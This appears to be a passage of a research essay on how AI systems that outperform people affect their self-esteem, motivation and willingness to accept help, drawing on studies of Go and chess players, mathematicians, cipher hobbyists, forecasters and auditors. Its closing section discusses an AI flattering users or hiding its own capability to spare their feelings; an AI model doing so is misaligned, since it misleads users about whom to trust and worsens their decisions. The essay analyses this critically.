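Brandenberger and colleagues distributed their questionnaire through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and they describe it as an informal temperature check. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. If the chance of staying had actually fallen for only half of all early-career mathematicians, those people would have to be 2.3 times as likely to reply as the others to produce the survey's 70% figure, which is quite possible. If the true share were 30%, they would have to be more than five times as likely to reply, which is harder to believe.

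The 70% figure also includes everyone whose chance of staying fell, whether from 80% to 75% or from 80% to 10%. It measures what people expect, and many of them may still stay.

Early-career scientists can also lose hope for reasons unrelated to AI. *Before the Exodus?* reports a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after major changes to US science funding began in early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from the share who recalled thinking so six months earlier. Mathematicians in the United States may have had similar worries about funding. Without a comparable group unaffected by AI, we can't tell how much of the 70% is due to AI, let alone to feeling inferior to it.

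### Puzzles that run out

Hobbyists are a useful comparison because they have no job to lose. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how AI let non-specialists read coded historical letters, work once done by scholars and dedicated hobbyists. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode in six hours a letter from 1809 that had gone unread for more than 200 years. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

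Some codebreakers had mixed feelings because the puzzles had become too easy to solve. They may have felt outclassed, but they also had fewer puzzles left, which would affect even a hobbyist with perfect confidence in her own skill. People can still play chess however many games an engine wins, whereas a cipher can be solved for the first time only once. Open problems in mathematics are similar to ciphers, except that a new proof often raises further questions.

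This news story covers only a few people, and journalists are more likely to hear from people with strong feelings than from those who moved on to another hobby. It still shows that people can regret AI's success when their income is not at stake.

### How the cases differ

| | Go and chess professionals | Early-career mathematicians | Cipher hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does their income depend on the skill? | Yes, but audiences pay to watch people | Yes, and employers may care mainly about results | Usually not |
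| Do people compete only with each other? | Yes, in official games | No, AI and its users can get there first | No |
| Can they use AI to learn? | Yes, and elite players have to | Yes, but some fear skipping the struggle | Yes, if there are puzzles left to practise on |
| Does AI use up the problems? | No | Often | Yes |
| How have they reacted? | Go moves improved and chess grew, though Lee retired | 77% of respondents were less motivated | Some had mixed feelings |

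The chance to learn from AI doesn't seem to be enough to keep people motivated. Many mathematicians in the survey said that AI helped them find results, understand papers or work on several projects at once, but one was more productive and much more pessimistic. The codebreakers show that people can also be unhappy without a financial reason.

A more promising explanation for why Go and chess survived is that their competitions exclude machines. Mathematicians could try to create something similar. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely less on papers when they hire, and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. These would show what a candidate understands without AI's help, much as a tournament game shows how well a player plays alone. Etingof and Gerovitch also want mathematicians to care less about who proved something first.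 That might reduce the threat to self-esteem, but young researchers would have to value the work of explaining mathematics, and many of them say they would leave the field to avoid that work.

Anicker argues that people let humans keep playing chess because they value human participation for its own sake, whereas in radiology an accurate diagnosis matters most. A radiologist can't ask patients to accept a worse scan reading just because a person made it. But she may find it easier than a chess player to defend her self-esteem, because few professions have a measure of skill as clear as an Elo rating. Anicker notes that where skill is hard to measure, people can emphasise what AI does badly and redefine the work around what they do well.

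The evidence from Go and chess also covers a longer period. Shin and colleagues' records run for five years after AlphaGo beat Lee, and Anicker's commentary extends to 27 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, whereas the mathematicians answered within weeks or months of the events that upset them. A survey of Go professionals in the summer of 2016 might have shown just as much discouragement, and many of today's discouraged mathematicians may adapt. The most discouraged Go and chess players may also have left long ago, leaving only those who could bear it.

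Mathematicians may provide the missing comparison, because AI is reaching some parts of mathematics faster than others. One respondent was not very discouraged so far, and thought this was partly because few people in their field had begun to churn out papers with AI. If motivation falls in each field only after AI arrives there, general worries about university funding are a less likely cause. To find out whether motivation falls because mathematicians compare themselves with AI, researchers would still have to ask them what they think of their own ability before and after AI reaches their field.

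## Does the way an AI offers help change how threatening it is?

A chess player decides when to consult an engine, but a lot of office software now offers help before anyone asks. Suppose the insurance analyst is halfway through reconciling two forecasts when the software offers to finish the job. The gap between her performance and the AI's is the same as it was the day before, but she may still feel worse because the offer suggests that she can't manage alone.

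### Help that nobody asked for

Psychologists studied how help between people can threaten self-esteem long before AI assistants existed. According to the research Parece, Ullman and Schulz summarise in *Intuitions about prosocial backfiring*, unrequested help is more threatening when the recipient can't repay it, can't blame her difficulty on something outside herself, or compares herself with the helper. People with high self-esteem tend to mind more, because the help implies they are incompetent, which contradicts their view of themselves.

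*Receiving instrumental support at work* (2003) reports an experiment in which 48 temporary office workers received help they had not asked for. They reacted badly unless their problem was unsolvable, which gave them an excuse for needing help. Even then, the effect of the help was only neutral.

The helper's rank also matters. Maryland Smith's *When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (2021) describes four studies, including one of consultants at a multinational firm, in which unrequested help from superiors was especially threatening. Help from peers could also be threatening, but help from subordinates was not. It isn't clear where an AI system would fit, since it takes the analyst's orders but forecasts better than she does.

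Unrequested help can hurt through comparison with the helper or through the judgement it implies, and the judgement alone may be enough. Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, gave 619 Dutch children aged 7 to 9 a set of puzzles and told them they had solved three out of six. The children then learned that a researcher had decided they needed the answer to the next puzzle, a hint, or no help. Children who got either the answer or a hint rated their ability about 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale than those who got no help. Of the 202 children who got the answer, 32 later said they had received no help.

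These children were told outright that someone thought they needed help, whereas an ordinary offer only implies it. The version of the study run over video calls found few effects. Hints also seem less harmful when people ask for them, as adults did when using GPT-5 for help with fractions.

An AI system can also make its help less conspicuous. *Dysfunctional Social Support*, a review of support at work, explains that help doesn't make people feel incompetent when they barely recognize it as help. For example, an AI system could tidy the analyst's data before she opens the files. But she can't check changes she doesn't know about, so this could let errors through.

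### Two experiments on unrequested AI help

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* reports two experiments in which full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation. The first had 761 participants, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, who wrote through Microsoft Teams. Participants either asked for help with ideas for the next project meeting or received a message offering it.

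They then rated five statements from 1 to 7: that the helper made them question their competence, made them anxious, challenged their ability, and challenged their status, and that they would probably lose status if they used its ideas. The average was their self-threat score. They also rated how willing they were to accept the help, how useful the technology was, and how likely they were to recommend that their company keep using it.

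The second experiment was preregistered and had 571 participants. The helper was an imaginary PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. Depending on the condition, it waited for a request, offered help and asked whether to proceed, or had already produced a draft from the participant's data.

| Helper and type of help | Self-threat (1–7) | Willingness to accept help (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
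| Taylor, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PPointAI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PPointAI, offers and waits | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PPointAI, has already made a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

People found help from both ChatGPT and Taylor more threatening when they hadn't asked for it. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations for Taylor but only 0.24 for ChatGPT. Even the highest average was well below the midpoint of the scale, so most people did not feel very threatened.

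In the first experiment, willingness to accept help was 0.42 points lower for each extra point of self-threat. Threat was 0.33 points higher when ChatGPT's help was unrequested, so it would explain 0.14 points (0.33 × 0.42) of the 0.52-point drop in willingness, or about a quarter. For Taylor, it would explain just over half. These shares may be too high, because people who already disliked ChatGPT could have rated it as more threatening and also refused its help. Most of the reluctance to accept unrequested AI help probably had other causes, such as the interruption or a loss of control.

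The wording of the messages may also have contributed. In the requested version, the participant stays in charge of the work and suggests that ChatGPT could "help me work on some ideas". In the unrequested version, ChatGPT proposes to work on the ideas itself, which takes some of the work away from the participant. The experiment therefore varied more than who spoke first, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios framed the help differently.

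In the second experiment, the researchers expected PPointAI to be less threatening if it asked before doing anything. It was slightly more threatening, by 0.09 points, but this could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 points less threatening to 0.36 points more, so asking permission would remove about half of the extra threat at best. The analyst has already seen the suggestion that she needs help by the time she can click "no".

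### Why requested help from an AI might be worse

Requested help was half a standard deviation more threatening when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from Taylor, a human colleague. Tesser's model predicts the opposite, because it holds that being outperformed by someone close is more threatening, and people feel closer to a colleague than to an AI.

The researchers explain this by reciprocity. A person who asks a colleague for help can return the favour later, so the two remain equals, but a user can't return the favour to ChatGPT. Reciprocity also explains why Taylor's advantage disappeared when the help was unrequested, since the recipient never agreed to owe a favour. According to Maryland Smith, colleagues can make their offers less threatening by presenting them as part of mutual help.

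The explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not measure whether participants thought they could help Taylor in return. Image concerns could also explain the difference. Two of the five statements are about status, and using ChatGPT's ideas may look like cheating, while using a colleague's is ordinary teamwork. An analyst who worried only about what her manager would say could therefore get a higher threat score with ChatGPT. Results for each statement would help separate these explanations.

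An experiment could have some participants correct an AI's mistakes before asking for its help, knowing that their corrections would improve it. If being able to reciprocate matters, they should find the help less threatening than participants who only receive it. The researchers suggest adding cues of reciprocity to AI systems but have not tested them.

### Comments on the user's work

An AI can also explicitly judge a person's performance. Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, had 92 people imagine writing computer code more slowly than usual. Some imagined asking an AI tool to take over. Others imagined the tool speaking first and telling them "you are taking more time than usual". On a seven-point scale of lost confidence in one's competence, people averaged 3.45 when they asked for help and 4.21 when the tool spoke first.

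A gap that size in such a small sample has a p-value of about .07 without adjustment, and it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and a tendency to worry. The effect of unrequested help was larger among people who thought they knew a lot about AI. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the offer from the effect of the remark about slowness, which would annoy people whoever made it. A message that blamed messy files instead would give the analyst an excuse similar to the one the office workers with an unsolvable problem had.

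*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 135 people in which unrequested help increased self-threat more when the task mattered to people's identity. Tesser's model predicts this, but it could also happen without any comparison, because people would mind an implied criticism more if it concerned something they prided themselves on.

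The participants who imagined ChatGPT, PPointAI or the coding tool never saw its work, so they had no evidence that it was better than they were. Their answers show that an offer of help can be threatening without an upward comparison. A more capable AI that interrupts people might threaten them through both the offer and the comparison, but these experiments did not test whether the two effects add together.

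### An AI that acts as an equal partner

*When working closely with AI backfires*, from Kozminski University, describes an experiment in which 221 knowledge workers from Germany and the Netherlands each developed a business idea with an agent built on GPT-4o. For some, the agent opened the conversation, volunteered ideas and treated the work as equally shared. For the rest, it answered only when addressed and deferred to them throughout. Participants then chose the best idea from their session and wrote a plan for carrying it out, and trained raters scored both.

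People with the more assertive agent chose worse ideas than people with the less assertive one (2.76 versus 3.24 out of 5). This difference almost disappeared among people whose sessions had produced highly original ideas. People with the more assertive agent also wrote worse plans, but mainly if they had used little of the AI's wording. With either agent, people who borrowed more of the wording wrote better plans, but they chose how much to borrow, so the borrowing may not have made the plans better.

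The researchers think keeping up with an active partner broke people's concentration just when they needed to weigh the options. Kozminski University's description of the experiment includes no measure of threat or self-esteem, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assertive agent made anyone feel inferior. People's choices could offer a clue, because distracted people should choose badly from both their own ideas and the AI's, while people protecting their self-esteem should mainly pass over the AI's good ideas in favour of their own.

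Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) had 486 people develop ideas with a language model that either rewrote their ideas or used questions or suggestions to help them elaborate. Rewriting, the more active form of help, improved the ideas but made them less varied, and people felt less ownership of them.

### Letting people change the answer

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. Adjusting forecasts gives people some control and lets them correct what look like mistakes. It might also protect their self-esteem, because a forecast that an analyst has changed from 412 to 420 is partly her own.

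Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. A statistical model's predictions for this task were off by about 80 bikes on average. One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and working alone. A second group had the same choice but could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw the predictions and could change them freely.

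51% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 74% when they could. The average error fell from 128 bikes to 110 and was 100 in the group that could change the predictions freely.

Adjusting has a cost in accuracy, which the overall improvement hides. If *u* is the share of people who use the model, *m* their average error, and *h* the average error of people working alone, then

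average error = *u·m* + (1 − *u*)·*h*

In the group that couldn't make changes, 51% of people used the model and had an average error of about 80, so those who worked alone must have had an average error of about 179. If people working alone in the second group did equally badly, its members who used the model had an average error of about 85. Their changes therefore made the predictions slightly worse, but this affected the group's average error much less than the increase in the number of people using the model. The estimate is rough because different people chose to work alone in each group.

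Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used each piece of information, such as the temperature. The charts had little effect. Of those who saw them, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. Their errors were a little smaller, but that difference could also be chance. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would need almost 1,300 participants to detect an effect this small.

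Letting people adjust predictions can make them less accurate, which is easier to see when the option to adjust doesn't also keep people from working alone. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people in Switzerland predicted American students' rankings in a maths test. They chose whether to receive predictions from an algorithm or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to submit the predictions unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust them, they chose it 7 percentage points more often, but the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

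People who could adjust the predictions changed 63% of them, but were slightly less likely to change those furthest from the truth. They were more confident in what they submitted than people who had to submit someone else's prediction, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. This difference may not reflect a benefit for self-esteem, because the second group had little reason to feel confident in a prediction that wasn't theirs. Greater confidence in a less accurate answer also isn't obviously good. Checking 20 predictions takes time that full delegation would save.

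### Answering before the AI does

An AI system can also wait to show its answer until the user has given her own. If she sees the AI's answer first, she anchors on it and adjusts too little. Committing to her own answer first forces her to think the problem through and gives her something to check the AI's answer against.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system was right about two defendants and wrong about a third. Half gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest saw the assessment first.

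The AI influenced people for better and for worse. On the case it got wrong, 66% of those who answered before seeing the AI's assessment gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. On the two cases the AI got right, 35% of those who answered first were right about both, compared with 63% of those who had already seen its assessment.

When the participants who had answered first saw the AI's wrong assessment and could revise their verdict, the share who were right fell from 66% to 43%. That was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first, so the result doesn't show that answering first protects people once they see the AI's answer. Only 10 of the 74 who answered first adopted the AI's verdict outright, but another 32 ended up choosing a medium probability of guilt, as if compromising between the AI's view and their own.

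Other experiments were more encouraging. In one by Green and Chen, described by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they predicted both before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing healthier meals followed wrong AI advice less often if they had answered first.

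Answering first takes more time, because the analyst has to do the whole task before the AI can save her any work. It may also make her reject good advice, since people who have already given an estimate tend to stay too close to it.

Answering before the AI does could help or hurt the analyst's self-esteem. If the AI answers first, she may never find out how she would have done. If she answers first, she sees her own figure next to a better one every time, which makes the performance gap hard to ignore and gives her an answer to defend. But she also gets regular proof that she can do the job. The people who drafted a text before AI refined it felt about as capable as unaided writers, so seeing a better version doesn't necessarily hurt self-esteem.

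### Less threatened, or just more willing?

Greater acceptance of an AI system's advice doesn't show that employees feel less threatened, though it may satisfy a company that wants them to use the system. Bohlen and colleagues measured which option people chose and how accurate they were, not how they felt about themselves. Sele and Chugunova came closer by measuring confidence, but only in the predictions people submitted.

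The scenario experiments suggest that reducing threat would have a limited effect on acceptance. If each point of self-threat really lowers willingness to use AI by 0.42 points, threat would have to fall by about 1.2 points to raise willingness by half a point. People who imagined using ChatGPT had average threat scores of 2.4 to 2.7 on a scale that starts at 1, so most of their threat would have to disappear. A design that makes people much more willing to use AI therefore probably also does something else, such as giving them control.

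Sele and Chugunova's results also suggest this. Their participants never had to choose between their own prediction and the algorithm's, so choosing another person's prediction would not have protected their belief in their own ability. They still chose the algorithm more often when they could change its predictions.

Researchers could test whether adjusting an AI's answers also protects self-esteem. They would first have an AI outperform people at a task and ask them how much they care about being good at it. They would then have everyone use the AI's predictions, let only half the people change them, and measure momentary self-esteem before anyone learned how accurate the results were. If adjusting protects self-esteem, it should help most among those who care most about the task. If people simply like having control, those who don't care about being good at the task should be just as keen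 to make changes, but being allowed to do so should not affect their self-esteem.

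## Can information about the AI or about oneself reduce the threat?

Instead of letting the insurance analyst adjust forecasts, designers could try to change what she knows about the gap between her performance and the AI's, or how she interprets it. Showing her the AI's mistakes should make the gap look smaller. Presenting the AI as a teammate should change how close she feels to it. Reminding her of her other strengths should make the comparison matter less to her overall sense of worth. Her manager could also tell her that forecasting was never the important part of her job. In Tesser's model, that would reduce the threat by making forecasting less relevant to her self-image, but she might also stop wanting to forecast well.

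### Showing the AI's mistakes

*When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less threatened by an AI that makes visible mistakes. The 138 participants, nearly all Italian, watched a nine-second video of a basketball going into a hoop. They read that either a professional video maker or an AI had made it. Half saw a flawless video, which was identical under both labels. The others saw a faulty video, and the fault depended on the label. In the AI's version the ball passed through the rim in a physically impossible way, while the human's version was shaky and pixelated.

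Participants then rated how they felt about the video's creator and how much they agreed with statements about identity threat, such as that advances in AI threaten human uniqueness. Negative emotions averaged 2.65 out of 7 with the AI label and 1.88 with the human label. Identity threat averaged 4.20 with the AI label and 3.53 with the human label. The mistakes had no statistically detectable effect on either measure, so people seem to have reacted to the AI label rather than to how well the AI had performed.

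However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Each of the four groups had only about 35 people, so a difference between the faulty and flawless AI videos had to be at least two-thirds of a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The identity questions were also about humanity, and probably few participants took personal pride in filming basketballs. A forecaster who sees the AI make a forecasting mistake may feel relief that these viewers had no reason to feel.

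Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can also put people off using it, as in the 2015 studies of algorithm aversion. Showing people an AI's errors to spare their feelings might reduce their trust in it without making them feel any better.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

People can handle an AI's mistakes better if they know which cases it tends to get wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 Americans judge whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Four of the five groups had advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to group people by how often the first model had been right about them. One group of participants could then see, next to each prediction, how accurate the AI was for similar people.

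| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups scored significantly higher than the group without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% they would have reached by always following the AI, so overriding it helped more often than it hurt.

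The evidence that the extra information caused this is weaker than it looks. Behzad and colleagues collected the data for the group without AI separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. Among the randomly assigned groups, the standard errors imply a p-value of about .15 for the difference between seeing the AI's accuracy for similar people and seeing only its prediction. The p-value for the difference between seeing the AI's confidence and seeing only its prediction is about .04, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

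The information could also increase over-reliance on the AI. The AI made eight mistakes, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that four came with a warning and the AI looked reliable on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people with either kind of detailed information were less likely to follow the AI on the four mistakes with a warning, but more likely to follow it on the other four.

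Behzad and colleagues measured neither threat nor self-esteem, and their AI was only two points more accurate than people working alone, which gave participants little reason to feel threatened. The same kind of information might matter more to the analyst. If she learns that the AI beats her at forecasting motor claims but not storm claims, she knows she isn't worse than it at one part of her job and has a reason to keep practising that part. But detailed, accurate information could also show that the AI is better at everything she does, and she could no longer take comfort in assuming that it must have a weak spot.

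### Why more confidence may not mean better decisions

Spitzer and Holstein (2026) found in *Believing vs. Achieving* that people's confidence in themselves was strongly related to whether they or the AI did the work, but only weakly related to how well the work turned out. Encouraging someone who has lost confidence after working with AI may therefore affect who does the work more than how good the result is.

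Their 240 participants, all living in the United States, did a similar task with a threshold of $50,000 and an AI that was 77% accurate. They first rated how capable they and the AI were at the task in general. Then, for each of 12 people, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to that case and decided whether to handle it themselves or delegate it to the AI. They did not see the AI's answers. Finally, they classified all 12 people on their own, so the researchers could calculate how accurate each human-AI pair had been. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

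People were much less likely to delegate a case when they rated themselves higher on it than they had in general, and the final answer was slightly less likely to be right. In the group that received no extra information, the estimates imply that a rise in self-rating large enough to halve the odds of delegating was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 1.5 percentage points, from 77%.

The researchers conclude that people are poor at sensing when they should delegate. Another likely reason is that the AI was not much better than the people. If a person's accuracy and the AI's are the same on the cases she keeps as on the cases she hands over, then

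change in accuracy = change in share delegated × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and the AI 77%. If encouragement leads her to keep half of the cases she would otherwise have delegated, the pair's accuracy on those cases falls by one percentage point. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it falls by ten. So the weak relationship in this experiment doesn't suggest that misplaced confidence is harmless when the AI is much more accurate.

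Greater confidence improves decisions only if it rises on the cases where the person is more likely than the AI to be right. General encouragement raises confidence on all cases, so the person also keeps cases they should have handed over. Spitzer and Holstein did not try to raise confidence, so their results show how it correlates with delegation but not how encouragement would affect delegation.

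Spitzer and Holstein varied what people knew about the AI. Participants given no extra information rated it about ten points out of 100 higher on specific cases than in general. Among those who had seen charts of the AI's accuracy for different kinds of people, the difference was three points and could have been chance. The charts did not weaken the link between people's general belief in themselves and their self-ratings on specific cases. Spitzer and Holstein suggest that people protect beliefs about themselves more than beliefs about a tool. But the charts contained nothing about the participants' own ability, and participants never learned their scores, so they had little reason to change their minds about themselves.

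Even beliefs about AI may change slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people form one overall expectation of an AI that does many tasks and revise it cautiously. How much they rely on the AI depends more on that expectation than on how well it performs. An analyst impressed by an AI's emails may therefore keep overestimating its forecasts, and feel inferior to it at a task it does badly.

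### Teammate or opponent

A better performer helps their teammates but puts their competitors at a disadvantage. Colpaert, Muller and colleagues (2015) tested whether a competitive or cooperative mindset changes how people rate themselves after a comparison with someone else, in *A mindset of competition versus cooperation moderates the impact of social comparison*. They were repeating a study by the psychologist Diederik Stapel. Investigators had found signs of fraud in 62 of his publications, though not in that study, so its finding needed an independent check.

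In the first experiment, 198 psychology students in France expected to either compete or cooperate with someone in the room. They read that this person was either a successful student with many friends or a struggling student with few. Then they rated themselves on qualities such as being bright and competent. Those who read about the successful student rated themselves higher (4.76 out of 7) than those who read about the struggling student (4.45), which is an assimilation effect. The effect looked stronger among students who expected to cooperate than among those who expected to compete, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .21).

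In the second experiment, 143 students took a test of visual attention and were all told that they had scored 65 out of 100. Their partner had supposedly scored 80 or 50. Before a second round, the researchers told some students that they would compare the partners' results and others that they would pool them. Among students who expected to compete, those with the better partner rated their own visual skills 0.79 standard deviations lower than those with the worse partner. Among students who expected to cooperate, the partner's score made almost no difference (0.06 standard deviations). This time, the effect of the partner's score differed significantly between the two mindsets (p = .03).

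Neither the partner's score nor the mindset affected how bright or successful students thought they were in general. People who lost the visual reasoning game to a supposed AI showed the same pattern. Regardless of mindset, students with the better partner also expected to score about seven points higher in the next round than students with the worse partner, so people can think less of their ability and still aim higher.

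When the two experiments were combined, the estimated effect of mindset was about half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.95. Stapel's studies had reported effects of more than two standard deviations. Cooperation therefore probably changes how people react to a comparison, but by much less than the original work suggested.

It is less certain that cooperation protects people from a superior partner. Neither experiment had a group that made no comparison, so cooperation may instead have removed the boost that people get from a weak partner. Colpaert and colleagues warn that weaker classmates could lower the self-evaluation of better students. If cooperation only removed that boost in the second experiment, telling the analyst that a superior AI is on her team would not help her.

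The results are also hard to reconcile with Tesser's model. Working together should make people feel closer, and closeness should make the other person's better performance hurt more when the task matters. Colpaert and colleagues rely on a different theory, the inclusion/exclusion model, in which a person can either measure herself against information about someone else, which produces contrast, or include it in her picture of herself, which produces assimilation. People who count an AI's output among their own abilities are doing something similar to assimilation.

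Calling an AI system a teammate may not be enough to reduce the threat. The French students believed that the researchers would actually pool their scores. If an employer calls the AI a teammate while working out how many analysts it could replace, the analysts are competing with it and will probably notice. An AI that behaves like a partner can also cause problems, as it did for the knowledge workers who chose worse business ideas with the more assertive AI agent.

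A proper test would describe the same AI to different people as a partner, a tool or a rival, without changing its performance or behaviour. It would also need a group that used the AI without learning how well it performed, to show whether any of the labels protects people or whether "rival" just makes them feel worse.

### Reminding people of their strengths

Self-affirmation means reflecting on something one values about oneself, often a personal value such as kindness or loyalty. In theory, people who feel secure in their overall worth have less need to defend themselves against a particular piece of bad news. Self-affirmation should therefore reduce the threat even if the AI is better, the task matters and nobody denies either fact.

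*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that tried this with highly experienced auditors. The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about why their strongest skills were important, and others about why their weakest were.

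Next, they worked on a case where a client's managers wanted to value an asset using an aggressive discount rate. A discount rate converts future income into today's money, and lowering it from 10% to 8% makes a payment due in ten years look worth 20% more. In every version of the case, a valuation specialist warned that the managers' rate was too aggressive. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI to reach that conclusion.

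Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the warning less weight when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist was less competent. As a result, they were more willing to accept the client's aggressive figure. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the AI-based advice. In the second experiment, some auditors wrote about their commute instead, according to Moone (2026) in *Study*, a University of Illinois article. Those who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group did, so writing about strengths had a benefit of its own.

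This is some of the better evidence that people reject good AI-based advice to protect themselves, because the researchers changed how the auditors felt about themselves but left the advice alone. The auditors listened to the specialist more after thinking about their own excellent analytical skills, whereas ordinary confidence would have given them more reason to trust their own view of the discount rate.

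Still, writing about weak IT skills may have reminded auditors that they couldn't judge an AI-based valuation, which is a sensible reason to give it less weight. Writing about analytical thinking may also have led people to read the case more analytically. And the adviser was a human specialist who used AI, not an AI that had outperformed the auditors, so they probably worried more that their profession now valued skills they lacked than that a machine was better than they were. Peecher and colleagues suggest that firms combine AI training with recognition of the skills auditors already have. They also advise calling the training "skill building", because "upskilling" implies that the auditors' current skills are not good enough.

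The advice was also always good, so an exercise that makes people more open to all advice would look equally successful in these experiments, but it would do harm whenever the AI was wrong. To show that affirmation improves judgement, the researchers would have to include some bad advice and find that affirmed auditors were no more likely than others to accept it.

Feedback after a failure can also support people by showing them how to improve. Fang, He and Ma (2025) report in *How to avoid collapse after one setback* that developmental feedback reduces the harm that spills over from feeling incompetent. If this also applies to losing to an AI, the feedback should probably compare the analyst with her own earlier work, since she could halve her typical error over a year and still be no closer to matching an AI that improves faster.

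Who starts the conversation may also matter. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, people found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, so an AI that volunteers reassurance could suggest to the analyst that she seems to need it. The auditors wrote about their strengths themselves, which may be partly why writing about them helped.

### Tact and accuracy

An AI could also protect people's self-esteem dishonestly, by hiding how capable it is or by praising users more than they deserve. AI researchers call such excessive praise sycophancy.

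The case for tact is that people can't make good use of information while they are defending themselves against it. The auditors received the same warning but weighed it differently depending on what they had just written about. Many comparisons with AI also have no practical use. A retired man who writes poems for his grandchildren gains nothing from hearing that a chatbot writes better ones. Reassurance can also mean a lot, as it did to the early-career musician in the study of daily AI users.

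The case for accuracy is strongest when someone has to decide whether to follow the AI, because she needs to know how likely each of them is to be right. Suppose an analyst is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. If the AI flatters her by saying she is right 80% of the time, and is falsely modest in saying it is right 75% of the time, she will reasonably keep her own answer whenever they disagree. She will then still be right only 70% of the time and get no benefit from the AI's advice.

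Accurate feedback can be useful even when it is unwelcome. In a study by Jones and colleagues, a language model argued with participants about their answers. Participants favoured a reliable adviser over an unreliable one only if they had learned the correct answers. Learning the answers also showed them when they had been confident and wrong.

Advisers in that study who used flattery tended to be more persuasive, so flattery doesn't always make people stick to their own answers. Its effect probably depends on what the AI praises. Telling the analyst that her forecast is excellent gives her a reason to keep it, while telling her that someone with her experience will see why a different figure is better gives her a reason to change it. Either kind of praise could leave her feeling good about a less accurate forecast.

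Saying nothing is a more honest form of tact, but in the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the AI's silences made self-rated experts more receptive to its advice and tended to make everyone else less receptive. A designer who makes an AI quieter to avoid irritating proud experts may therefore leave less confident users with less help. The researchers also chose the silences at random, whereas an AI that kept quiet to be polite would do so mainly when the user had made a mistake, which is when she most needs to hear from it.

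The case for accuracy is stronger when a decision depends on whether the person or the AI is better. The scenario experiments on offers of help suggested that reducing self-threat may do little to make people accept an AI's help. But a false belief about who is better affects every case on which the two disagree. It can also affect bigger choices. For example, a student can't sensibly decide whether to specialise in forecasting if the AI she practises with is hiding what it can do.

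However, accuracy doesn't require daily reminders that the AI outperforms the analyst overall. She needs to know how far to trust it on the claims in front of her, and she can learn that without the reminders. The AI could give the overall comparison only when she asks, as long as it still tells her before she submits a forecast if it thinks her figure is wrong.
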